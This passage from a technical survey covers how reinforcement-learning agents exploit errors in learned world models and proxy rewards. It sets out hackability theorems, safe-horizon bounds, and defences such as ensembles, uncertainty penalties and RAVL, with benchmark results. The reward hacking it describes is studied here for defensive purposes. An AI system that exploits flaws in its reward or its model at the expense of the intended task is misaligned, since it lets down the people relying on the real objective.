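Skalse and colleagues had already given a definition of the same form for rewards. They fix the environment and compare a true reward function with a proxy, the imperfect reward an agent trains on. The two rewards are hackable if some policy scores higher than another under the true reward but lower under the proxy.

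Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, while the true reward ranks them the other way. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because ignoring the kitchen turns some differences into ties and some ties into differences but never reverses a strict preference.

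Skalse and colleagues proved that hackability is unavoidable on any policy set with an open subset, again leaving aside trivial and equivalent rewards. Their proof relies on return being linear in the reward, so that doubling every reward doubles the return. Return is not linear in the transition probabilities, because a change at one step alters which states the agent reaches at every later step. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore uses the argument about polynomials, which covers both cases and yields the earlier theorem as a corollary.

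The paper also proves that every exploitable pair of models yields a hackable pair of rewards. The proof takes two policies that the models rank differently and keeps the real environment and its reward. It then defines a second reward for each state and action, proportional to how much more often the worse policy visits it than the better one does. The worse policy scores higher under this second reward. This result connects the two concepts only weakly, because the construction uses the learned model only to select the two policies, and negating the original reward would also reverse their order. The shared theorem about inversions is a more informative connection.

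The converse is false. Suppose an agent has only two policies, always pressing a red button or always pressing a green one. One reward function gives a higher reward for red and another for green, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. But both rewards depend only on the button pressed, so errors in predicting the next state can't change either return, and no pair of transition models is exploitable.

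For finite policy sets, however, Skalse and colleagues showed that every reward function has a non-trivial proxy that ranks the policies somewhat differently but never reverses the order of any two. (The 2026 paper adds a missing condition, which excludes sets whose policies differ along only one dimension of behaviour.) The result covers the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment. The corresponding guarantee for transition models fails. The counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns the reward at every step, another earns it in only one of the two states, and the third never earns it. Every possible transition model ranks them in that order, so no two models rank them differently, as the guarantee would require.

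The guarantee fails here because the ranking cannot go wrong, so the failure is not a problem for anyone using a world model. It is still unknown which finite sets allow two models to differ in their rankings without reversing any pair.

### The safe horizon

An inversion between returns of 10.00 and 10.01 matters little. The same paper therefore introduces a tolerance, ε, measured in units of return. Two models are ε-exploitable if some pair of policies satisfies

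J₁(π) − J₁(π′) > ε and J₂(π′) − J₂(π) > ε.

If no pair does, the models are ε-unexploitable. They may still disagree about a ranking, but never by more than ε on both sides.

Two models cannot disagree this strongly unless the prediction for at least one of the two policies is off by more than ε. Lobel and Parr's bound says when such an error is impossible. Setting the bound equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon:

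H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2.

Here δ is again the largest total variation distance between the two models, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most H, the models are ε-unexploitable on every set of policies. With ε = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. The safe horizon is 11 steps for δ = 0.01 and 101 steps for δ = 0.0001, so reducing δ by a factor of 100 makes the safe horizon about nine times longer.

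The horizon grows this slowly with accuracy partly because the tolerance ε is held fixed. The highest possible return equals the effective horizon, so a tolerance of 1 is 9% of the maximum at 11 steps but only 1% at 101. If the tolerance is instead a tenth of the maximum return, the horizon can grow almost in proportion to accuracy under the same bound.

| Largest error δ | Safe horizon, ε = 1 | Safe horizon, ε = 10% of maximum return |
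|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

A two-state example shows that the formula cannot be improved without further assumptions. A robot earns 1 for every step it stays on a platform. It can use a safe gait or a risky one that has a 1% chance per step of making it fall off for good. The model swaps the two gaits' risks, so each of its predicted probabilities is off by at most one percentage point. At a horizon of 11, the safe gait returns 11 and the risky one 10, but the model predicts the reverse. At a horizon of 100, the model predicts a higher return for the risky gait, which earns about 50, than for the safe one, which earns 100.

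The ε-test counts an inversion only if both differences exceed ε, so it can miss a large real loss when the predicted advantage is small. The drive through the table loses 0.86 in reality, but its predicted advantage over the short way round is only about 0.035, so this pair passes the test with ε = 0.05. Staying within the safe horizon gives more protection than the definition requires, because it limits the model's error on every policy to ε. The policy that looks best in the model is then at most 2ε worse than the truly best one.

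### Limits of the safe horizon

The formula gives a worst-case bound, partly because δ is a maximum over all states and actions. A single badly predicted cupboard can therefore determine δ for the whole building, even if no reasonable policy goes there. In the three-state example, with an effective horizon of 10, the paper compares the bound with the largest actual disagreement for two exploitable models found by random search. The largest disagreements are 0.66 and 4.35, and the corresponding bounds are 8.79 and 8.52.

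Second, total variation distance ignores how far apart two states are. If the robot is certain to move to one square and the model predicts the square next to it, the distance is 1, the same as if the model had predicted the far side of the building. With δ = 1, the safe horizon is only 1 + ε. The theorems cover only finite sets of states and actions, and extending them to the continuous positions and speeds of a real robot would probably require a different measure of error. In offline learning, nobody can calculate δ, because it covers transitions missing from the dataset.

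Planning over a shorter horizon is the obvious response to an inaccurate model. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, tested this on 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions. They estimated a model from a small number of rollouts, planned in it with various discount factors γ, and scored the resulting policies in the true environment at γ = 0.99. With little data, planning with a smaller γ gave better policies, and the best γ rose as the data grew. They argue that a short horizon limits overfitting. At γ = 0, errors about the next state cannot affect the plan. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal under some transition model, so the planner is more likely to choose a bad one because of noise in the data.

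But shortening the planning horizon does not change the task. Jiang and colleagues' worst-case bound on the resulting loss is the difference between the two horizons multiplied by the largest reward. If the largest reward is 1 point per step, planning over 11 steps in a 100-step task could lose up to 89 of 100 points. The safe-horizon theorem would guarantee a reliable ranking by 11-step returns, but ranking by 100-step returns could give a different order. Short rollouts in practice involve the same trade-off.

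### How often optimisation finds an inversion

The theorems prove that inverted pairs exist, but a training algorithm visits only some policies, and Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimising a proxy reward too strongly lowers the true return. They generated grid worlds, random environments and tree-shaped ones, drew pairs of reward functions at random, and blended each pair to produce proxies at varying distances from the true reward. Then they optimised each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return was lower at full strength than at some weaker setting. According to the theorem, nearly all the proxies tested must have been hackable, so in most cases the inversions did not cause such a drop.

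This figure depends on how the researchers sampled their environments and is not direct evidence about errors in transition models. Ariq and Ahmad ran a small test of those errors on two simulated bodies, a cheetah and a walker. They trained 45 policies for each and used a learned model to predict the policies' returns over 500 steps. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of policies ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, was 0.962 for the cheetah and 0.800 for the walker. Ignoring ties, the model ordered about 98% and 90% of the pairs correctly. The 500-step horizon is far longer than the worst-case formula would allow for any realistic model.

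However, the model had not influenced those policies during training. When Ariq and Ahmad trained ten policies per body further inside the model, without updating it, the real return fell by an average of 22 points for the cheetah and 29 for the walker. The predicted return also fell, by about 5 and 17 points, so on average the model underestimated the loss rather than predicting a gain. One cheetah policy's return dropped from 329 to 150 in the real simulator while its predicted return rose from 371.6 to 372.9. The ε-test would understate this inversion, putting its size at 1.3 points although the real loss was 179.

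A more useful measure would account for both the real loss and the chance that training reaches it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests correlation as one possible basis for a graded measure, citing *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which redefines reward hacking in terms of correlation. Where the harmful errors lie also matters. Bhamidipaty and colleagues, who study repairing models with human comparisons, accept that exploitation is essentially unavoidable in theory but expect it to concentrate in practice where epistemic uncertainty is high. If they are right, a restraint on the policy could act only in regions where data is thin, provided the agent can identify those regions.

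## Ensembles, short rollouts and uncertainty penalties

An ensemble gives the agent a rough way to find where data is sparse. Networks trained on the same data usually make similar predictions where there are many transitions, but can differ widely where there are few. A training program can use these differences by running the policy on all the networks, or by subtracting a penalty from the reward wherever the networks look unreliable. It can also limit exploitation without estimating uncertainty, by keeping imagined rollouts short enough to stay close to real data.

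### Training on several models at once

Kurutach and colleagues call their ensemble method ME-TRPO. It keeps the usual loop of data collection, model fitting and policy improvement, with these changes.

1. Fit K models to all the real data. The models have the same design and differ only in their initial weights and in the order of their training batches.
2. Generate imagined rollouts. At every step, pick one of the K models at random and use its prediction as the next state.
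3. Update the policy on these rollouts with trust-region policy optimisation.
4. After every five updates, estimate the policy's return in each model separately. Continue while more than 70% of the models predict an improvement. If the policy keeps failing this test for 25 updates, stop and collect new real data.

With five models, the 70% rule requires at least four of them to predict an improvement.

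Suppose only one of the five models predicts that the robot can drive through the table, and that crossing it takes three steps. The robot gets through only if the random draw picks that model at all three steps, which has a 1 in 125 chance. Switching between models adds noise to the imagined world, as raising the temperature did in the Doom experiment, but only where the models disagree rather than everywhere.

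Kurutach and colleagues report that ME-TRPO matched the final performance of leading model-free methods with about 100 times less real data. They shortened the tasks to 100 or 200 steps, which gave errors less time to compound, and supplied the true reward function instead of learning it. ME-TRPO needed less data but more computing time. The simulated humanoid took about 100 hours, mostly to train the models.

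Performance kept improving as the ensemble grew from one model to 5, 10 and 20, especially for the half-cheetah and the ant, whose dynamics are harder to learn. Picking a model at random at every step was the most robust way to use the ensemble's predictions. Using the mean or median prediction at each step did not prevent exploitation, and the half-cheetah's real return fell late in training. The mean of five models is in effect a single model, whose errors a policy can learn to exploit. Keeping one randomly chosen model for a whole rollout also allowed exploitation.

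The hundred-plan example shows why averaging is a weak defence. Ninety plans follow familiar corridors and are worth 1. The other ten lead into dead ends and are worth 0, but their estimates are 30 times noisier. Averaging five models with independent errors divides the typical error by √5, or about 2.2. The highest estimate is then about 1.1 for a corridor and about 2.1 for a dead end, so the planner still usually picks a dead end. With about 20 independent models, the two highest estimates would be equal, but the planner would still pick a dead end nearly half the time.

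The 70% rule does better, but it also becomes less reliable as the program considers more options. Suppose the robot is following an ordinary corridor and the program considers switching to a dead end. A single model wrongly predicts an improvement 37% of the time, while at least four out of five independent models do so only about 7% of the time. If the program considers ten dead ends, at least one passes the rule about half the time.

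### Short rollouts from real states

An imagined rollout that begins at the robot's starting square takes many steps to reach the last metre in front of the door, and by then its errors may have compounded. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) avoid this in *When to Trust Your Model* with branched rollouts. Their algorithm, MBPO, runs many short rollouts instead of a few long ones. Each starts from a state drawn from the real data, which may be right next to the door, and follows the current policy inside the model for only k steps.

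A policy for a long task still needs to know what happens after step k. MBPO therefore trains a critic, a network that estimates the return still to come from a given state and action. (A later critique of offline methods concerns the states where such rollouts end.)

How long should the rollouts be? Janner and colleagues prove a bound that depends on two quantities. One is ε_π, the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the action probabilities of the current policy and those of the policy that collected the data. The other is ε_m, the model's average error, also in total variation distance, on the states the current policy visits. With h = 1/(1 − γ) for the effective horizon and r_max for the largest reward, their bound simplifies to

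real return ≥ branched return − 2r_max [h²γᵏε_π + hkε_m].

The first term comes from starting in states that an older policy reached, and it shrinks as the rollouts get longer. The second comes from the model's errors and grows with every imagined step. Lengthening the rollouts from k − 1 to k steps lowers the first term by hγᵏ⁻¹ε_π and raises the second by hε_m. The first imagined step therefore helps only if the model's error is smaller than the change in the policy. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best length is 11 steps for ε_m = 0.09 and 69 steps for ε_m = 0.05.

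The bound is useless as a performance guarantee at these values. In the second case, where the largest reward is 1, it allows a shortfall of about 1,700 points, although no return can exceed 100. It is useful only for judging the balance between the two terms.

ε_m is also difficult to measure, because the program has data from the old policy's states but not from the new one's. Janner and colleagues first derived a bound that uses the error on the old states and assumes that this error grows as much as it could on the new ones. Each extra step worsens that bound by at least 2hε_π and improves it by at most hε_π, so the best length is always zero, which means not using the model at all.

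To find out how fast the error grows in practice, they trained models on one policy's data and tested them on policies from later in training. The error rose as the policies moved away from the original one, but more slowly when the model had more training data. The case for using the model depends on this measurement as well as on the theorem.

In experiments, MBPO also used an ensemble of seven networks, choosing one of the five most accurate at random for each simulated step. On the standard 1,000-step version of the ant task, it took 300,000 real steps to match the performance that SAC, the model-free algorithm it builds on, reached after 3 million. Running SAC with a similar number of policy updates but no model sped up learning only slightly.

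On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training. Keeping them at one step throughout retained much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, even though the model was accurate enough to produce them. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

Janner and colleagues also checked whether the policy exploited the model. On Hopper, predicted returns closely tracked real ones, and in the other environments the model tended to underestimate the real return. They credit the short rollouts with preventing exploitation, but the ensemble and the steady supply of new real data probably helped too.

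### Deriving a penalty for uncertainty

Offline learning lacks that supply of new data. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) adapts MBPO to this setting by subtracting an estimate of the model's error from the reward. The derivation starts from the gap between predicted and real return.

Take a rollout that runs inside the model for j steps and then switches to the real environment. At j = 0 the whole rollout is real, and as j grows it becomes entirely imagined. Moving the switch one step later replaces a single real transition with an imagined one. Let V(s) be the real return that the policy would collect from state s onwards, and let

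G(s, a) = average V(s′) if the model chooses s′ − average V(s′) if the environment chooses s′.

If the policy would really earn 40 points from the predicted next square but only 30 from the actual one, G is 10. Adding up the effects of moving the switch gives an exact formula for the gap:

J(π, M) − J(π, env) = average of γG(s₀, a₀) + γ²G(s₁, a₁) + … over rollouts inside M.

The program cannot compute G, because it does not know V. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Putting a share d of the probability on the wrong next states can therefore change the average of V by at most d/(1 − γ). Now suppose that some function u(s, a) is never smaller than d, the total variation distance between the model and the environment at that state and action. Then γG is at most λu, with λ = γ/(1 − γ), and

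J(π, env) ≥ average of r̃₀ + γr̃₁ + γ²r̃₂ + … over rollouts inside M, where r̃ = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can maximise the right-hand side. A policy may still visit states where the model is wrong, but the penalty there is at least as large as the return the error could add.

The guarantee follows in a few steps. Write U(π) for the discounted sum of u along π's imagined rollouts, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalised return. The real return of π̂ is at least its penalised return, which is at least the penalised return of any other policy π. That in turn equals J(π, M) − λU(π), and J(π, M) is at most λU(π) below the real return of π. So, for every policy π,

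J(π̂, env) ≥ J(π, env) − 2λU(π).

The learned policy should therefore do nearly as well as the policy that collected the data, since the model is usually accurate on the states that policy visits. It should also do nearly as well as any better policy that stays where u is small. The loss this guarantee allows depends heavily on the horizon. At γ = 0.99, λ is 99, and an error of 0.001 at every step allows a loss of about 20 points out of 100. With an error of 0.01, the allowed loss exceeds 100 points, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

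The assumption about u is much stronger than the assumption of bounded rewards, which is mild. Like δ in the simulation lemma, u has to cover transitions missing from the data, so nobody can check the assumption offline.

### How MOPO estimates the error

In practice, Yu and colleagues replaced u with an estimate from an ensemble. As in MBPO, they trained seven networks and generated rollouts with the five that had the lowest error on held-out data. Each network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for every part of the next state and for the reward. MOPO combines each network's standard deviations into one number and uses the largest of the seven numbers as the estimate. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

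This version of u measures the spread predicted by the least confident network, not how much the networks disagree. In a deterministic simulator, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, that spread comes from what the network failed to learn. In a random environment it would also include aleatoric uncertainty, so u would penalize a robot for looking at the draughty window however much data it had. Lu, Ball and colleagues point out in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that earlier offline model-based work had covered only deterministic environments.

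Yu and colleagues also tried a penalty based on disagreement, measured as the largest distance between any one network's mean prediction and the average of all the networks' mean predictions. They compared both penalties with no penalty and, where the simulator allowed it, with a penalty equal to the model's true error. The figures are average returns with standard deviations.

| Penalty | Half-cheetah, mixed data | Walker, mixed data | Half-cheetah, jumping | Ant, running at 30° |
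|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread | 6406 ± 35 | 1916 ± 611 | 4017 ± 144 | 2531 ± 137 |
| Disagreement | 6449 ± 115 | 1924 ± 752 | 3577 ± 461 | 2256 ± 288 |
| None | 6409 ± 429 | 1421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5625 | 19 ± 49 |
| True error | 6984 ± 148 | – | 3819 ± 136 | – |

On the half-cheetah's mixed data, the penalty made almost no difference to the average. It mattered most in the last two tasks, where the recorded bodies had learned to run straight ahead before the researchers changed the reward. To do well, the policy had to leave the recorded behaviour, which gave it more chances to exploit the model. The penalised policy did better than anything in the ant's data, where the best rollout would have earned 2,312 under the new reward. But although the penalty can keep a policy away from bad predictions, it cannot replace missing data. At an angle of 60°, the policy averaged only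 841, well below the best recorded 1,954.

The main test at the time was D4RL, a set of offline benchmarks. Yu and colleagues used twelve of its datasets, covering three simulated bodies and four levels of data quality. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. MOPO averaged 36.7, compared with 23.5 for MBPO on the same data and 25.1 for imitating the recorded actions. It did badly on Hopper with a mixture of expert and weaker data, scoring 23.7 against 56.0 for MBPO and 111.9 for imitation.

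### Halting at a threshold

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), published at about the same time, uses a stricter method. It trains four networks and measures the largest distance between any two of their predicted next states. If this distance exceeds a threshold, the method classifies that state-action pair as unknown. An imagined rollout that reaches an unknown pair moves to a HALT state, where it stays permanently and receives a reward of −κ at every step.

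Suppose the robot has to cross one poorly known square to reach a familiar corridor. MOPO subtracts a penalty for that square, but the policy can still collect the reward beyond it. MOReL ends the rollout at the square, so the policy learns to avoid that route even if the corridor is valuable. Yu and colleagues see the freedom to take a few risky actions as an advantage of MOPO's softer penalty. However, a large enough overestimate of reward can outweigh a finite penalty, whereas under MOReL the policy can't earn any reward predicted beyond the halting point.

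Kidambi and colleagues prove that the return in their pessimistic model cannot exceed the real return by much, provided the model is accurate in the known region. They also bound how much a policy can lose by avoiding the unknown region. With rewards between −1 and 1, that part of the bound is 2/(1 − γ) times the average of γᵀ, where T is the step at which the best policy would first enter the unknown region. Missing data is therefore most harmful when the best policy needs it early. At γ = 0.99, that part of the bound is about 1.3 points if T is 500 and 181 points if T is 10.

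In MOReL's experiments, a policy trained without the halting state often did as well as the best model-free offline methods, but with further training its real return could drop within a few hundred updates. With the halting state, learning was stable, and the return in the pessimistic model never rose far above the real one. The quality of the data still limited performance. On the ant task, MOReL reached a return of 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy but only 1,001 with data from a random one.

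MOReL averaged 64.4 on the twelve D4RL datasets, compared with MOPO's 36.6. But Lu and colleagues note that MOReL used a later version of the datasets with better data, so the gap doesn't show that halting rollouts is better than a softer penalty. They also raised a MOPO-style method's score to 65.2 on the original version by tuning its settings.

Researchers still halt rollouts that enter unreliable regions. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends such imagined rollouts with zero reward from then on, instead of a negative one. This deters a policy only if it would have earned a positive total reward by continuing. In a task with mostly negative rewards, the policy would do better by ending the rollout early.

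### Errors that all the models share

A penalty can correct the choice in the hundred-plan example. Suppose the planner has only one model but is given the typical size of each estimate's error, and subtracts 1.5 standard deviations from every estimate. The highest estimate for a dead end falls from about 4.6 to 0.1, while the highest for a corridor falls only from 1.25 to 1.1, so the planner now usually takes the corridor.

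An ensemble is meant to supply those error sizes, which the planner could not get from a single set of estimates. If five models make independent errors, their estimates will differ by about 3 for a dead end and about 0.1 for a corridor. But if all five make the same error and value the dead end at 4.6, their disagreement is zero, so the penalty is zero and the planner drives into the dead end. Averaging, random switching and the 70% rule fail too, since they also depend on differences between the models.

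Partly shared errors are more likely than identical ones. Write each model's error as a shared part plus an independent part. If the variances of these parts are σ_s² and σ_i², then

variance of the average error = σ_s² + σ_i²/K, and expected variance between the models = σ_i².

Adding models shrinks only the part of the average error that the models don't share, and measuring disagreement detects only that part. Suppose nine tenths of the error variance is shared. The five models' estimates for a dead end then typically differ by about 0.95, although the real errors are around 3. After averaging the estimates and subtracting 1.5 times the disagreement, the best dead end still has an estimated value of about 3.0, compared with 1.2 for the best corridor.

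The models in an ensemble are likely to share errors because they usually have the same design, training data and loss. If every recorded forward move took the robot one square ahead, all the networks may learn that rule despite their different initial weights, and apply it even when the table is in the way.

Lu and colleagues measured how well uncertainty estimates track the model errors that policies exploit. They trained policies inside a model without any penalty and picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They ran these policies in the model, then loaded each imagined state and action into the true simulator to find the correct next state. The best estimate combined the networks' disagreement with their predicted spread. Its rank correlation with the true error, where 1 is a perfect ranking, was 0.79 for Hopper but only 0.61 for the half-cheetah. On recorded data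 from other policies, the half-cheetah correlation was 0.82, so the estimate was less reliable on the states that the exploiting policies reached.

These correlations show that ensembles miss some exploitable errors, but they don't show how many of those errors the networks shared. Lu and colleagues found that the model sometimes predicted states far from the data accurately. In those cases, a low uncertainty estimate and the low penalty it produces are correct.

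### Choosing the weight of the penalty

The theory gives λ = γ/(1 − γ), but only if u bounds the total variation distance. MOPO's u is a predicted spread, in different units, so Yu and colleagues chose λ by experiment. For most D4RL datasets, they tried values of 1 and 5 for both λ and the rollout length, and kept the combination with the best final score. Measuring that score requires trial runs in the real environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

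The best values may lie far outside that range. Lu and colleagues searched automatically over λ, the rollout length, the number of networks and the type of penalty. Across the twelve datasets, the best λ ranged from 0.21 to 39 and the best rollout length from 5 to 47 steps. Part of the spread in λ reflects the different scales of the penalties. The tuned agents averaged 65.2, against 34.2 for their own run of MOPO. On the Hopper dataset where MOPO had done badly, the tuned agent used MOPO's type of penalty but with λ raised from 1 to 39 and the rollout length from 5 to 43 steps, and the score rose from 24.9 to 105.8.

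Long rollouts did well partly because they could recover from errors rather than simply accumulate them. Lu and colleagues observed sudden spikes of error, after which a rollout could return to states that the model predicts accurately. A penalty that catches these spikes makes longer rollouts usable. Janner and colleagues had no such penalty, which may be one reason short rollouts suited their method better.

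Lu and colleagues also tested a version that used the same settings for every dataset and adjusted λ during training to meet a fixed target. It averaged 49.0, which means that much of the gain did not depend on tuning for each task separately.

Too large a λ makes the planner reject good plans as well as bad ones. In the hundred-plan example, a dead end still wins about 27% of the time with a penalty of 1.5 standard deviations, but less than 1% of the time with a penalty of 3 standard deviations. Now suppose that one of the poorly known rooms really contains a shortcut worth 3. Its estimate would beat the best corridor about 72% of the time without a penalty, 19% with the smaller penalty, and 1% with the larger one. The planner rejects both the shortcut and the dead ends because their estimates are uncertain.

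### A walking robot trained from recorded data

*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) found the same trade-off with ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. In the paper's system, RWM-O, a recurrent network processes the last 32 observations and passes the result to five small output networks. The penalty is λ times the variance of the five mean predictions. On test rollouts, this variance roughly tracked the true prediction error.

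They trained policies with several values of λ and tested them outside the learned model.

| λ | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | High predicted reward, but the robot collided or failed to walk |
| 1.0 | Predicted reward rose steadily and the robot walked |
| 2.0 or more | The robot stood still or made only small movements |

With a fourfold change in λ, the robot went from exploiting its model to hardly moving. Li and colleagues list the need for careful tuning as a limitation of their method.

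Li and colleagues then trained a policy on about an hour of data (180,000 transitions) from the physical robot and ran it on the hardware. To their knowledge, it was the first walking policy that a robot had learned entirely offline through a learned model. They showed the result on video but reported no score. The task was easier because the policy that collected the data could already walk and the recordings contained no falls or collisions. They say this narrow data largely explains the good performance, since the penalty kept the new policy close to movements that already worked.

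RWM-O's five output networks all take their input from the same recurrent network, so a mistake there affects every prediction. Training five complete models would remove that source of shared error, but not the errors that come from training on the same data.

### Keeping several policies instead of one penalty

The best λ also depends on what happens after offline training. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that train offline and then continue learning in the real environment. It compares policies that put different weights on predicted return and on avoiding uncertainty. When the online task matched the offline one, the most cautious policy did best. When the gravity, friction, noise and rewards changed, the policy with the highest predicted return did best, perhaps because it explored more beyond the offline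 data.

Their method, HiP3, therefore treats high predicted return and low uncertainty as separate goals and trains a pool of policies that balance them differently, rather than committing to one λ. Once the agent is online, HiP3 uses a rule to select one policy at each step, based on the current state and the rewards each policy has earned so far, and updates only that policy.

Training several policies with different fixed values of λ is simpler but can miss useful compromises. Suppose three policies score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on the two goals. Whatever the weights, one of the two extreme policies has a higher weighted sum than the balanced one, so no fixed λ would select the balanced policy. HiP3 instead trains policies toward different ratios between the goals. On four changed tasks it averaged 82.1, against 62.6 for a pool trained with fixed weights and the same budget for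 policy training.

HiP3 needs real interaction to learn which policy suits which state, and its standard form also runs the candidate policies on the new task to decide which to keep. An agent that must work from its first deployment has no such feedback, so its designers still have to choose in advance between caution and predicted return.

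## Experiments that question what uncertainty penalties do

MOPO's penalty raised scores, and so did many later penalties. Researchers took these gains as evidence that the penalties keep policies away from the world model's errors. One way to test this is to give the policy a model with no errors. The penalty then has nothing to correct, and the policy should do at least as well as before.

### A perfect model that makes the policy worse

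In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics. They kept the rest of the usual offline procedure, in which a policy and a critic train on short imagined rollouts from recorded states. With no uncertainty about the dynamics, every uncertainty penalty is zero. Methods that differ only in their penalty then become the same algorithm, so one set of runs can represent all of them.

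The comparison is with MOBILE, a leading penalty method at the time, which penalises disagreement between the value estimates that the different models imply. The figures are D4RL scores. "Medium" data comes from a partly trained policy, "mixed" data from all of that policy's training up to that point, and "medium-expert" data from that policy and an expert. The last two columns show results for RAVL, the researchers' own remedy.

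| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | Penalty methods, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
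| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

Removing every model error cut the average score by more than half. The paper's abstract says existing methods "completely fail" under the true dynamics. This is accurate for Walker and two of the three Hopper datasets, but the half-cheetah scored about the same on two datasets and lost about a fifth of its score on the third.

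The researchers also tested models of intermediate accuracy on Walker's medium-expert data by blending the learned model's predictions with the true outcomes. MOPO failed as the blend approached them, even with penalty weights from 1 to 200.

### States that nobody can leave

With the true dynamics, only one thing separates this procedure from ordinary online learning: the rollouts stop after k steps, often just one or five, instead of running for a whole episode. The critic has to estimate everything that happens afterwards. It learns from the update

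Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′)).

The update corrects the critic's value at a state s using a target that includes its value at the next state s′. This works as long as some other transition starts from s′, so that the value at s′ gets corrected too.

For example, a robot in a corridor of four squares, A, B, C and D, can move one square forward or stay where it is. The dataset contains only squares A and B, and k is 2. If the robot keeps moving, it produces the rollouts A → B → C and B → C → D.

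| Transition | Value the critic updates | Value it uses in the target |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | A | B |
| B → C | B | C |
| C → D | C | D |

The rollout from A ends at C. This causes no trouble, because the rollout from B passes through C a step earlier and shows what can happen next. But no rollout can leave D, because the robot can't get there before step 2, when the rollout ends. Sims and colleagues call D an edge-of-reach state, meaning one that some policy can reach at step k, the last step of the rollout, but that no policy can reach sooner.

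Suppose D is a dead end worth 0 and the critic's initial guess is 5. The program can generate a million more rollouts without trying an action from D, so nothing corrects the guess. At γ = 0.99, the error gives C a value of 4.95, B 4.90 and A 4.85.

The policy then turns this error into a systematic overestimate. It favours actions the critic rates highly, so it moves towards edge-of-reach states the critic overrates and avoids those it underrates, much as the planner with a hundred plans picked the dead ends.

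The values can also grow without limit. The critic is a neural network, so an update that raises the value of C usually also changes the value of D. As a crude example, suppose the estimate for D always stays 2% above the estimate for C. Each update then multiplies the value of C by 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098. After 1,000 updates, the value of C is about 17,000 times as large, although the robot has earned no reward.

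### Rewards below 10 and values above ten billion

When Sims and colleagues trained on the benchmark's medium-expert data for Walker with a learned model and no penalty, the critic's value estimates rose beyond 10¹⁰. In principle, model exploitation could have caused this, with the policy finding states where the model predicts huge rewards that do not exist.

The predicted rewards rule this out. At γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 100 times the largest reward, so a correctly computed value of 10¹⁰ would require rewards of around 10⁸. The policy's rewards in the model averaged 3.96 per step on this dataset, the same as under the true dynamics. Receiving that reward at every step forever would give a return of only 396. Average predicted rewards were also close to the true ones on the half-cheetah's medium data (4.89 against 5.01) and Hopper's mixed data (2.37 against 2.44).

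The check does not rule out milder exploitation. A robot whose model lets it drive through the table still collects the ordinary reward of 1 at the door, so its rewards would look normal. But such an error cannot produce a value of ten billion.

To show that edge-of-reach states can cause such a collapse, Sims and colleagues built a small environment where they could calculate the correct values. The state was a point on a plane, and each action moved it. Rollouts started inside a central square and stopped after 10 steps instead of the full 30. Training used the true dynamics throughout. Performance improved for about 25 epochs, but then the policy began aiming for places it had not visited. After about 160 epochs it was reaching edge-of-reach states, and performance collapsed. The final policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary point at the edge.

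The researchers then repeated the training but replaced the critic's estimates with the correct values at edge-of-reach states only. This changed the values of just 0.4% of the states in training, and the policy learned the task. The correct values are unknown for the simulated bodies in D4RL, so the evidence there is less direct: the exploding value estimates, the normal rewards and the failure under the true dynamics.

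### Several critics instead of a penalty

RAVL, short for Reach-Aware Value Learning, makes the critic cautious instead of the model. It trains several critics, ten on nearly all the datasets, and uses the lowest of their estimates in the target:

Qₙ(s, a) ← r + γ × the smallest of Q₁(s′, π(s′)), …, Q_N(s′, π(s′)).

Where training has corrected the critics many times, their estimates are close together, so taking the lowest changes little. At D, the estimates are still uncorrected and can differ widely. If they range from −2 to 5, the target uses −2 and the policy no longer has an incentive to go there. An extra term in the training loss keeps the critics different, so they are less likely to all overrate D. If they all did, taking the minimum would not help, just as an ensemble of world models cannot detect an error that all its members share.

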